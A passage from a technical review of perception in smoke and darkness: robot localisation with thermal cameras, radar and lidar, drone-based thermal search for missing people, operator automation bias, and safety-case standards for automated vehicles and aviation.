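Few groups have tested such methods near flames. Van Manen, Sluiter and Mersha (2023), in *FirebotSLAM*, recorded thermal video from a robot in a parking garage where two wood fires were burning. Their software built a map as the robot moved, using two thermal cameras 8 cm apart and no inertial sensor. It corrected for drift whenever it recognised a place the robot had already visited.

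Heat from the fire helped at first by warming the building unevenly, which gave the images more contrast and made points easier to match. In an ordinary room at normal temperature, the software could not find enough points to start, even after the researchers added heat sources. But in the longest and hottest recording, about an hour after ignition, the software lost track of the robot's position as the robot entered the garage.

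Some walls in that recording were also about 10° off in orientation. A robot whose heading is off by 10° ends up about 1.7 m to one side after 10 m, enough to miss a doorway. Van Manen and colleagues had no independent record of the robot's true path, so they could not measure its position error. They judged the estimated path accurate enough for the robot to retrace its route. However, the smoke was thin, and they have not yet tested the robot in the thicker smoke from burning cars.

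### Tracking position with radar, and when to switch

Radar measures how fast each object approaches or recedes. If a robot moves at speed v, a stationary object at an angle θ from its direction of travel appears to approach at v·cos θ. When the robot moves at 1 m/s, a wall straight ahead appears to approach at 1 m/s and a pillar 60° to the side at 0.5 m/s. The software can calculate the robot's velocity from several such readings and add it up over time to get the robot's position. A person walking past or a false echo can corrupt the result.

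Radar can also map the surroundings. In *See Through Smoke* (2019), the lidar map of a 12 m corridor was poor even at the lowest of three smoke levels, while a model using radar reconstructed the corridor at all three. The model had learned to turn sparse radar points into a map in clear air. Such a model could show a plausible wall across an open doorway, so its maps need checking in buildings unlike those it was trained on.

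In an outdoor test with smoke generators, *AF-RLIO* (2025) measured a position error of 12.8 m for a robot using lidar and inertial sensors. The error fell to 0.63 and 0.67 m with two methods that included radar, and to 0.55 m with a method that adapted the mix of lidar and radar to the conditions. Adding radar therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and adapting the mix reduced the error by about another 0.1 m.

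A robot that normally uses lidar needs a way to detect when it becomes unreliable. In *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) calculate one position for the robot from lidar and another from radar. Their software summarises each lidar scan in twelve numbers, such as how many points it contains, how bright they are and how far apart the two calculated positions are. A neural network trained only on clear-air data reconstructs these numbers. The robot switches to radar when the network's average error exceeds a threshold set in clear air, or when no lidar scan has arrived for 1.5 seconds.

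In one run through dense smoke, the software switched away from the lidar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar stopped supplying data. The lidar position continued to drift until it was typically about 18 km from the combined estimate, although the robot was still in the tunnel. Averaging the two positions would have given a result about 9 km out. This is the strongest answer to the concern about conflicting sensors, because the robot detected the unreliable sensor and stopped using it.

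The combined position differed from the radar position by 1.1 m in that run, but this doesn't measure accuracy, because the radar served as the reference and the robot was using it for most of the run. When the researchers left out the numbers that describe how the lidar points are distributed, the switch came at 125 seconds instead of 78. They had no independent record of when the lidar became unreliable, so either time could have been too late or needlessly early.

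The method is also too slow for a car, though a slow robot may be able to wait. At five scans a second, each window of 100 scans covers 20 seconds, and the software then averages the error over up to 50 results, which can take another 10 seconds. After the switch, the robot depends only on radar and inertial sensors, so it has lost much of its redundancy when conditions are worst.

### How closely artificial smoke resembles a fire

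Many of these experiments used smoke machines, which are safer and easier to repeat than fires. The tunnel tests that compared several radars, for example, used a theatrical fog machine with a water-based fluid. Ladstädter (2023) reports in *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel* that cold artificial smoke cannot reproduce a real fire, because it is a different substance and spreads differently. Water-based fog may scatter a laser much as fire smoke does, but it does not heat the robot, coat its sensors with soot or form a glowing layer under the ceiling.

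Words such as "dense" also don't specify how much light gets through, and Mukherjee and colleagues give no density in either paper. If visibility is 10 m, the extinction coefficient β is about 0.3 per metre, and a lidar pulse reflected from a wall 5 m away returns with about 5% of its clear-air strength. If visibility is 1 m, the pulse returns with less than a trillionth of its clear-air strength. (Both figures assume that smoke weakens the laser as much as visible light.) People would call the smoke dense in both cases, but the lidar might still be usable at 10 m visibility, whereas at 1 m it would not detect the wall. Without a measured β, a fire service cannot tell which condition a result applies to.

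### Finding people through smoke

A robot that knows its position still has to find people, and heat from a fire can make them hard to distinguish with a thermal camera. On a cold night outdoors, a person is often the warmest object, but a room near a fire may contain many warmer ones. If the fire has heated a wall to about 35 °C, bare skin in front of it has almost no contrast in the thermal image. *Learning-enabled collaborative intelligence in search and rescue robotics*, a survey, notes that thermal sensors also produce false detections from heat sources other than people.

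In *Local Variance-Guided Adaptive Infrared–Thermal Sensor Fusion Framework for Human Target Detection*, Shen, Diao and colleagues (2026) combined near-infrared and thermal images to detect people in simulated dense smoke. They gave more weight at each point to whichever image had more local detail, then passed the result to a small detector. Its recall was 99.89%, compared with 99.58% for near-infrared images alone, which means it missed about 4 of 3,772 people instead of about 16.

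The test set has only 942 original images. The rest are three flipped or brightened copies of each, so four misses could be the same person missed in all four versions. Nearly every image contains one person, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms in empty rooms. A robot searching a large building will pass through many empty rooms, and each false alarm could send firefighters into danger when there is no one to rescue.

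The high score for near-infrared alone is also surprising, since near-infrared cameras do little better than ordinary ones in dense smoke. People probably remained fairly visible in most of the images. Shen and colleagues did not test thermal images alone, so it is unclear how much the near-infrared camera contributed. A useful test would be to increase the smoke until near-infrared fails, then measure what the combined system still detects.

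### Firefighting robots in service

Fire services already use robots, mainly to keep people away from the most dangerous places. Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) describes how the Los Angeles fire department uses a remotely operated machine so that crews do not have to enter places they might not survive. *Ukraine's new 1.3-ton robot firefighter shoots water up to 50 meters* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the company Rovertech and Ukraine's state emergency service have developed a second version of the Zmiy robot, which can also carry wounded people. Rescuers received the first version in 2025.

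Hyundai has donated several robots to South Korea's fire agency. Fox News' *Robot firefighters enter burning buildings first* reports that they have infrared cameras and spray themselves with water to withstand surroundings of nearly 1,500 °F (about 800 °C). Software scans the terrain and helps steer around hazards, while crews outside watch live video and plan their entry. This resembles driver assistance more than automated driving, since people still interpret the scene. Remote operation depends on a radio link, which thick walls can block.

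Some manufacturers claim much more autonomy. At a trade show in January 2026, Widemount Dynamics presented a robot that uses radar to move through thick smoke and puts out fires on its own, according to *CES 2026* in Tomorrow's World Today. The use of radar is consistent with the experiments, but the article gives no error rates or smoke densities. The same outlet's *Robot Dogs Are Now Carrying Fire Hoses and Scouting Disaster Zones* states that DEEP Robotics' machines use lidar to see through thick smoke, but smoke made lidar unreliable in the tests above. A fire service should ask for the sensors' measured range in smoke before buying such a robot.

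It is unclear whether any fire service has a robot that uses a VLM. Most of the published research is in simulation. *VULCAN* (2026) uses a VLM to help several simulated robots search a burning building together. *FireNav* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that follow spoken-style instructions, such as directions to a particular room, through simulated indoor fires. It found that cleaning up smoky images before the model uses them can damage details the robot needs, even when the picture looks better. Its system therefore uses the cleaned image only where it helps the robot choose a route.

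### Recognising smoke is a different task

Detecting what is behind smoke and detecting the smoke itself are different tasks, and a sensor that is good at one may be bad at the other. Once smoke had filled the garage in van Manen and colleagues' test, it no longer showed up in the thermal images. That helps a robot to navigate, but a system using those images to report smoke would have missed it.

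In *SmokeBench*, Qi, Li and Barnes (2025) tested whether multimodal models can recognise wildfire smoke. They asked each model whether smoke was present in 5,046 images with smoke and 1,000 without, all from fixed cameras in Southern California. The table shows how often models correctly reported smoke, by the size of the plume in the image.

| Model | Smallest plumes | Medium plumes | Largest plumes | Correct on images without smoke |
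|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 77% | 93% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 71% | 88% | Not reported |
| Idefics2 | 48% | 60% | 71% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
| InternVL3-14B | 9% | 38% | 64% | 99% |

Every model did worst on the smallest plumes, which are typical of a fire that has just started. Contrast mattered much less than size. GPT-4o recognised 74% of the faintest plumes and 78% of those that stood out most.

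The last column is needed to interpret the others. Idefics2 reported smoke in half of the smoke-free images, so it was close to guessing, even though it seems good at finding small plumes. GPT-4o's 53% on small plumes is hard to judge without its false-alarm rate. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong on 1.8% of smoke-free images, which would mean about 26 false alarms a day for a camera that takes one picture a minute.

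Qi and colleagues also asked models to draw a box around the smoke. They scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The four general-purpose models they tested scored 0.000. Grounding DINO, which is designed to locate objects from a description, scored 0.245, and YOLOv8n, a small dedicated detector, scored 0.773.

The zeros probably overstate the weakness in locating smoke. When the researchers cut each image into 12 tiles and asked about each one separately, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.456 for overlap. It evidently could locate smoke to some extent but could not express the location as coordinates. The box test did not include GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

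The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do much better. A fire service that wants early warning should still test them on small plumes and smoke-free images, and compare them with a dedicated detector, which is also cheaper to run. The equivalent test for an indoor robot is whether a model detects thin smoke early enough for the robot to slow down or turn back, which wildfire photographs cannot measure.

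## Thermal drones, missed people and the human operator

Rescue services use thermal drones to look for missing people because a small drone can cover an area in minutes that would take a team hours on foot. From 50 or 100 m up, a person fills only a few pixels of the image, and a detector or a tired operator has to find those pixels in thousands of frames of rock and trees.

### How many pixels a search needs

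Detecting a warm spot, recognising it as a person and identifying who it is are separate tasks that need progressively more detail. In the late 1950s, the US Army scientist John Johnson showed volunteers scale models through night-vision equipment and measured how much detail they needed for each task. Under the resulting Johnson criteria, a viewer has a 50% chance of detecting an object about 2 pixels across, recognising its type at 8 pixels and identifying it at about 13.

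The drone maker DJI recommends aiming for a 79% chance, citing an international search and rescue manual. DJI's *SAR Altitude Guide Results* gives the requirement for that chance as 4, 15 and 25 pixels.

Suppose a thermal camera with a 45-degree view and an image 640 pixels wide looks straight down from 120 m, the usual European height limit. The image covers a strip of ground about 99 m wide (2 × 120 m × tan 22.5°), so each pixel covers 15.5 cm. A body half a metre wide is about 3 pixels across, enough to detect a warm spot but not to tell a person from a deer. The table gives the greatest height at which the same camera meets each requirement.

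| Task | Pixels for a 50% chance | Greatest height | Pixels for a 79% chance | Greatest height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a warm spot | 2 | 193 m | 4 | 97 m |
| Recognise a person | 8 | 48 m | 15 | 26 m |
| Identify the person | 13 | 30 m | 25 | 15 m |

Searching from lower down takes longer. At 10 m/s, with no overlap between strips, this drone needs about 17 minutes to cover a square kilometre from 120 m and about 42 minutes from 48 m. A pilot can instead search from high up and descend only to check warm spots, but this saves time only if there are few of them.

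Camera angle also matters. For a standing person, DJI advises flying at 50 m with the camera tilted 30 degrees below the horizontal, which shows the person's full height. The person is then 100 m from the lens, so the camera in the example would show them about 11 pixels tall but only 4 wide. From directly above at 50 m, the same person would be a blob about 8 pixels across.

These numbers are useful for planning a flight, but they don't predict the result of a search. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, by Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, states that the 1958 criteria no longer reflect current research, which also considers weather and the content of the scene, and that differences between human viewers have had little testing. The criteria also describe human viewers, not detectors.

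### Trees, warm ground, clothing and animals

A Norwegian Police paper on search technique gives two conditions for finding someone: a clear line of sight and enough colour or thermal pixels. *An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting ‘Poacher’ Detection with Drones* (Doull, Chalmers and colleagues, 2021) measured how trees and time of day affect detection. Groups of five volunteers stood or walked in Tanzanian woodland while a drone hovered above them, usually at 50 m. It carried a thermal camera at dawn and dusk and a colour camera at midday. Five people with no experience of the task then searched 1,400 still images, as did an automated detector.

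The table shows the chance of finding a person who is standing still, with the camera pointing straight down. The figures are calculated from the study's statistical models.

| Tree cover | Thermal at dawn, human viewers | Thermal at dusk, human viewers | Colour at midday, human viewers | Thermal, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 92% | 90% | 63% | 86% |
| 25–50% | 84% | 79% | 48% | 86% |
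| 50–75% | 71% | 64% | 30% | 70% |
| Over 75% | 50% | 43% | 3% | 57% |

Thermal images were much better than colour ones under dense trees, but viewers still missed about half of the people there. Human viewers did slightly worse at dusk than at dawn, probably because rocks and trunks were still warm from the day. The two cameras never flew at the same hour, which makes the comparison between them less reliable. The researchers did not try the thermal camera at midday, when they expected hot ground to hide people, or fly either camera in the middle of the night.

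Tilting the camera to 45 degrees made people harder to find in the thermal images, possibly because warm tree trunks hid or resembled them. DJI's advice to tilt the camera may therefore suit open ground better than woodland.

The detector found 73% of the people in the thermal images, slightly more than the human viewers' 69%, but it raised 1,059 false alarms, compared with their 168. Warm rocks caused the most trouble for the detector. Where rocks covered less than 40% of the ground, 11% of its detections were false. That share rose to 29% with moderate rock cover and to 57% where rocks covered more than 70% of the ground.

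On a hot day, a person may be neither the warmest nor the coolest thing in view. *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* (Büttner, Führer and colleagues, 2026) shows a summer scene with temperatures from 14.5 to 46 °C. Skin at 33 °C would appear mid-grey in that image. The researchers note that a detector then has to rely on the shape of the body, which requires more pixels.

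Clothing hides much of the heat that remains. From 120 m, a face covers only one or two pixels of the camera in the example, and a hat or a face-down position hides it. A foil emergency blanket can make a person even harder to detect, because it emits little heat and reflects the cold sky.

Thermal drones find animals much more easily on open ground than in forest. *Use of aerial thermography to reduce mortality of roe deer fawns* reports that early-morning flights over Czech fields, at about 40 m, found up to 100% of the fawns in a field. *Drone-Based Thermal Imaging in the Detection of Wildlife Carcasses and Disease Management* reports that drones found 97% of carcasses in meadows but only 24% to 36% in forest, depending on the type of forest. Fresh carcasses were the hardest to find, at 14%. Older ones were easier, probably because decay and maggots produce heat. A person who has died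 recently may be similarly hard to find.

Combining many images can partly overcome tree cover. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber in which a drone merged thermal images taken along its flight path. In the merged image, leaves at different heights blur, while a warm body on the ground stays sharp. The system found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest, with one false alert. But the drone flew at a height of about 35 m and only 1 m/s, covered about 6 hectares in eight flights, and needed people to stay still.

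### Detectors and people on search images

Most thermal datasets show people larger than they appear in a real search. Büttner and colleagues therefore tested detectors on 1,988 thermal images from rescue operations and joint exercises with rescue services, in which a person is typically about 10 pixels tall. The best detector, trained on the researchers' own images taken from cable cars, towers and bridges, scored 0.55 on mAP50, a measure from 0 to 1 that averages precision over all levels of recall. The best detector trained on another dataset scored 0.31.

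Ten people then searched 200 images each, with ten seconds per image, and all of them did better than the best detector. Five belonged to rescue teams, but they did only slightly better than the five beginners. The scoring may have favoured the people, because their marks counted as correct if they overlapped the true outline by more than 10%, whereas mAP50 requires 50%. A box of 10 by 8 pixels that is off by two pixels in each direction overlaps the true box by only 43%, although a rescuer would find the person just as easily.

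The human viewers also worked for only about half an hour. The detector needed about 3 milliseconds per image and does not get tired. The fawn study named loss of attention and tiredness as the main risks to its success in practice.

Venkat and Anjali tested thermal detection on 2,898 drone images with 12,312 labelled people. Earlier tests on these images were flawed because frames taken seconds apart appeared in both the training and test data. When the researchers kept whole recordings out of training, their own small detector's recall fell from 32.7% to 12.3%. A standard detector, YOLO11n, found 54.5% of the people in recordings it had not been trained on, with about one false alarm every seven frames. The images come mostly from towns, so results in mountains could be better or worse.

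The researchers also filmed one person with a colour camera to see how clothing and posture affect detection. When the person kept still in earth-toned clothes, at heights of 60 m and above, the best version of YOLO11n included them among its 16 strongest detections in at most 7.5% of frames. With a bright vest, this rose to as much as 100% at 90 m and 95% at 60 m, but stayed low at 117 m. The clips also differed in posture and tree cover, so clothing may not account for the whole difference. Still, search teams are likely to be looking for people such as an injured hiker in a brown jacket, who is very hard to detect with a colour camera.

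### AegisBench: search detectors in low light

Many search drones also carry colour cameras, but most detectors for these cameras were trained on pictures taken in good daylight. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three detectors of different designs on two sets of search images, HERIDAL and SARD, and tested them in simulated smoke, dust, rain, flood water and low light. They chose each detector's confidence threshold using clear images and then left it unchanged, as a rescue service would have to do during a search.

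The table gives recall as they reduced the light in the test images.

| Detector and image set | Full daylight | 33% of the light | 13% | 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, HERIDAL | 74.5% | 45.1% | 11.0% | 0% |
| RT-DETR, HERIDAL | 79.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv11, HERIDAL | 76.9% | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, SARD | 87.9% | 41.9% | 7.7% | 0% |
| RT-DETR, SARD | 88.8% | 26.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
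| YOLOv11, SARD | 89.1% | 18.4% | 0.7% | 0% |

The hardest setting corresponds to a dim dusk, not full darkness. Lowering the threshold would not have helped the detectors, because a score that covers all thresholds also fell almost to zero. However, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in images where RT-DETR found none, so people were still detectable at that light level and the choice of detector mattered.

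The simulation darkens the picture, adds noise and shifts the colours towards blue, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test which of these changes made detection worse. If it was mainly the darkness, brightening the picture might help. Further training on milder low-light images raised recall at the hardest setting to between 6% and 19% on SARD, so the detectors could learn to use some of the information left in the darkened images.

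A test on real night images gave a similar result. In 300 drone images taken at dusk or night, YOLOv11 found 2 of 759 people, and the version with extra training found 4. The images show street scenes with artificial light, unlike the search images the detector was trained on. There was no matching test on daytime street scenes, so it is unclear how many misses were due to darkness.

The study is small, covering three detectors and two datasets, one with only 101 test images. Its authors are students at Flower Mound High School in Texas. They published their code and detailed results, so a rescue service can repeat the tests on its own detector. The study is good evidence against relying on a colour-camera detector at night without testing it, but they did not test thermal cameras, so it gives no evidence of how well a thermal detector would do.

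### Why an empty frame hides the failure

As with a car in fog, an empty result does not show whether the area is empty or the camera could not record someone who was there. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that as conditions worsened, most of YOLOv11's boxes on SARD disappeared, while the remaining ones stayed close to the right place. An operator therefore doesn't see boxes drifting off people, which would have warned that detection was getting worse.

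The harm comes from what the searchers conclude. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a missing walker is in a certain valley, and a drone with 90% recall finds nothing there. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the walker is in the valley falls to:

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

Searching elsewhere then makes sense. But if recall in that night's conditions was actually zero, the chance that the person is there is still 50%, and the team has moved away from the most likely place.

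Something similar happened with colour images in the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who went missing in Japan. Venkat and Anjali summarise an account by Manzini and Murphy, who ran a detector on 18,759 frames from the search. The detector had found 84% of the people in the HERIDAL benchmark, but it gave no useful lead in the real search and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people. It also missed members of the search team in the pictures, and these misses could be recognised only because somebody knew the searchers were there.

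A rescue service can deliberately run the same check before a search by having a colleague in ordinary clothes lie down in similar terrain while the drone flies over at the planned height. If the detector misses the colleague, the service should not count an empty result as a completed search. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also suggest using the drone to measure light levels during the flight, which is easy and would let the software mark an area as unsearched. A thermal search would need a different measure, such as the temperature difference between a person and the ground.

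### When almost every alarm is false

Missing people are rare in search footage, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a flight records 10,000 frames and the missing person is in 5 of them. A detector with 90% recall that also raises an alarm on 1% of the empty frames will give, on average, 4.5 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real.

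| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, false alarms on 1% of frames | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 90% recall, false alarms on 0.1% of frames | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| YOLO11n on thermal images (Venkat and Anjali) | 2.7 | 1,400 | 0.2% |

A detector whose alarms are 96% false can still be very useful. At ten seconds each, an operator can check 104 alarms in about 17 minutes, while checking all 10,000 frames would take almost 28 hours. At YOLO11n's measured rates, checking the alarms would take about four hours. Many of those alarms would probably be repeats for the same warm object, and software could group them.

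The five frames with the missing person are also likely to be consecutive, so the same tree or cold coat could hide the person in all of them. That could make the detector miss all five in as many as one search in ten, compared with one in 100,000 if its misses were independent.

The false-alarm rate changes from place to place. Venkat and Anjali set thresholds for a colour detector at one mountain location and applied them at others, where the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. They then had the drone send its 16 strongest detections in each frame to a larger model on the ground. Recall rose from 44.9% to 53.7%, but the change in false alarms was too uneven to count as an improvement. The drone also had to transmit about 2.5 megabits a second, which could be difficult in a valley or when several drones share one radio link.

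### How operators respond to alarms and silence

An operator who dismissed every alarm in the first example would be right 96% of the time, which makes it hard to keep checking carefully. Research on other kinds of visual search suggests that rarity alone causes misses. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave volunteers a task resembling baggage screening. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

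If a detector had 90% recall and the operator wrongly rejected 30% of its real alarms, the whole search would have a recall of 63%. A rescue service therefore has to measure the detector and the operator together. One way to keep operators alert is to occasionally insert images of people into the footage and tell the operator afterwards, as airports do with pictures of weapons. This also measures how often operators miss people.

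Operators can also trust a system too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among the most experienced, but it still dropped from 82% to about 46%.

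Radiologists rating a scan and drone operators watching video do different work, so these percentages may not apply to drone searches. Over-reliance is also likely to take a different form in a search, with the operator no longer looking at frames without alarms, much as the safety operator in the Tempe crash stopped watching the road. The team will then miss anyone the detector misses. If there is time, a second person could check a random sample of the frames without alarms, taking more of them from places where the missing person is most likely to be.

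### Drones that choose where to search

Some researchers want multimodal models to direct the search as well as interpret the images. *ESARBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated mountains, desert and coast, where a drone had to find clues such as tents and backpacks and then the victims. The best method found 13.9% of the victims, compared with 2.7% for a drone that moved at random. All the methods used the same detector to report victims, so its misses may have lowered every score.

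*UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (Zhan and Yuan, 2026) tested 11 multimodal models on real colour images from low-flying drones. The models could not reliably locate objects or estimate the drone's height. The study did not use thermal images, which vision-language models often misread even at close range. For now, a dedicated detector and a planned flight pattern are the safer choice.

### Navigating at night by thermal camera

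A search drone also has to track its own position, and satellite signals can fail in valleys or under jamming. Allen and Greeff (2026), in *Lights Out*, made a 3D map from daytime photographs and labelled its surfaces by type, such as buildings, trees and water. At night, a model labels the thermal image in the same way, and the software shifts the map until its edges match those in the image. Over 6.5 km of night flights, the median position error was 1.5 m after the researchers corrected for a constant offset.

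About 6% of positions were off by more than 5 m. On one route, 25 of the 27 large errors were in three small areas, such as one where a large building filled the view. A drone that crosses such an area gets one bad position after another, so averaging them won't help. The method also failed on the lowest route, at 50 m, because the images often showed only one kind of surface. Fifty metres is close to the height at which the camera in the earlier example can recognise a person. The researchers ran the software on recordings after the flights, so it has not yet steered a drone.

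### Armed drones

Rescue operators have good reason to accept many false alarms, because a false alarm wastes time but a missed person may die. With an armed drone, a false identification can itself kill someone. Eight pixels may be enough to recognise a person, but a thermal image at that resolution does not show whether the person is a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. When there are only a few fighters among many civilians, the low base rate also means that a detector could be wrong about most of the people it marks as fighters. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally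 binding.

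## What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. A detector's recall describes how it performed on one set of images, so the safety case has to show what that result implies for a search on a particular hillside or a car on an unlit road.

### Scores, certificates and checklists

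A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this car brakes in time for pedestrians on unlit roads at up to 45 mph". The developer breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support, for example that the detector finds a darkly dressed person from 60 m and that the brakes act within half a second. The developer then has to explain why the smaller claims together establish the large one. The two in this example do not, because neither covers a person who steps out from behind a van 20 m ahead.

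A benchmark score can support one of the smaller claims, but only if the benchmark resembles the stated conditions. The detector used in the search for Patricia Wu-Murad had found 84% of the people in a benchmark, yet it gave the searchers no useful lead.

A certificate is an authority's decision that a product met certain requirements. It may rest on a safety case, but it doesn't include the reasoning, and it covers only those requirements. A car could pass every test in the US emergency braking rule and still not brake for a pedestrian at 55 mph.

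Compliance with a checklist shows that the developer carried out the listed activities, but not that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. The safety case failed to expose the fire hazard that most likely destroyed the aircraft. Someone making the same assumption would have approved Uber's route in Tempe, because its cars had travelled it about 50,000 times before the crash there.

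### What the road standards ask of perception

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic equipment malfunctions. The standard's concept phase requires an item definition, a hazard analysis and risk assessment, and a functional safety concept, according to iTeh Standards. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, where D is the most demanding. For a thermal camera, the engineers would ask what happens if the image freezes or a memory error corrupts the detector. The standard does little to address a detector that works as designed but misses a person in fog. The 2018 edition is current, and Serbia's national standards body lists part of the next edition as being at the draft ballot stage in October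 2026.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that case. Its central concept is the triggering condition, a feature of a scene that turns a weakness in the system into hazardous behaviour. The reflective strips in the IIHS tests are an example. The Honda and the Mazda evidently had some weakness in recognising people, and the strips exposed it. Developers have to look for such conditions, test them, and fix the weakness or restrict the system's use. They also have to argue that the dangerous scenarios they haven't found are rare enough. That is much harder, because they can't design tests for conditions they haven't thought of.

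EU law on fully automated vehicles makes the same division. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses "functional safety" for malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without a fault, including missed detections, fog, rain and sunlight.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to AI. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* gives its scope as dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements. According to iTeh Standards, it covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, architectural measures that limit failures, and evidence for an assurance argument, among other topics. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less international agreement than a full ISO standard. It doesn't detail particular methods such as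 deep neural networks, so it gives carmakers no procedure for testing a VLM.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, lists what the whole safety case for an autonomous product has to address, but sets no minimum performance for perception. It also requires independent assessment and measurements in service that would reveal a false assumption. For instance, if the case assumes that the car loses track of a pedestrian at most once in 1,000 km, the developer has to keep counting those losses after launch.

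For a single model, the most practical guide is the University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published in 2021. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and the part of the argument that uses it. An engineer might start from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian and derive a testable requirement, such as locating 99% of people between 20 and 60 m away to within half a metre. The data must then include enough people at those distances, and the tests must measure how accurately the model locates them. AMLAS assumes that the developer controls the data and the training, which a company that buys access to a general VLM does not.

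### Road rules that require a safety case

Developers mostly follow these standards voluntarily, but many countries are about to make a safety case a legal requirement for self-driving vehicles. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two parallel sets of rules on automated driving, one for each of the treaties its members have signed. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety management, credible test methods and continuous monitoring of vehicles in service, and must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Neither set covers driver assistance such as Tesla's FSD, because the driver is still responsible for watching the road.

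The rules set few numerical requirements for developers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. This suits a problem like fog, where a single test would cover only one density and one droplet size. But approval authorities then have to judge the developer's safety argument, and many may not be ready to. According to a proposal to the forum, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop safety-critical AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the forum's guidance on what counts as evidence was still a draft that year.

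Neither set yet binds manufacturers everywhere. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including Britain, Japan and the EU's members. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives these countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to do so in about a month.

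Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for signatories of the other treaty, including the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides how much of it to write into national law. So far, NHTSA has asked for comments on new guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs gives the closing date as July 31, 2027. A binding US requirement therefore looks distant.

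Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in 2024, will require an automated vehicle to be able to drive itself safely and legally, but the government is still working out how to apply it. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles for judging whether a vehicle meets this requirement, including that vehicles should adapt to the weather, respond to hazards early and operate only within their designed limits. The department decided against a numerical target, partly because small early fleets could not produce enough data to show whether they had met it. Consultation on the principles ran until September 2026, and the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework.

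At night, how safe a car must be depends heavily on which human driver it is compared with. Britain and the UN regulation both use a careful and competent driver, which excludes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Such a driver slows down in fog, so a car with no better vision than a person's could meet the standard by doing the same. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable situations. If that means actual drivers, the standard is lower, because some drivers on dark roads are drunk or distracted.

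### Aviation and fire-service robots

Aviation authorities are more cautious about machine learning, partly because their usual way of testing software doesn't work for it. Engineers normally check that their tests exercise every part of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nearly every input exercises all of a neural network, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

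The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for "learning assurance". The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will cope with new inputs and disturbances. This includes documenting the path from raw data to each version of the model, testing on independent data that reflect real operation, and quantifying how far good results should carry over to new inputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained on labelled examples before they enter service, and will exclude them from components with the two highest assurance levels.

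The FAA, the US aviation regulator, reviews AI systems project by project. One of its first cases was a Collins Aerospace neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, who can ignore the suggestions.

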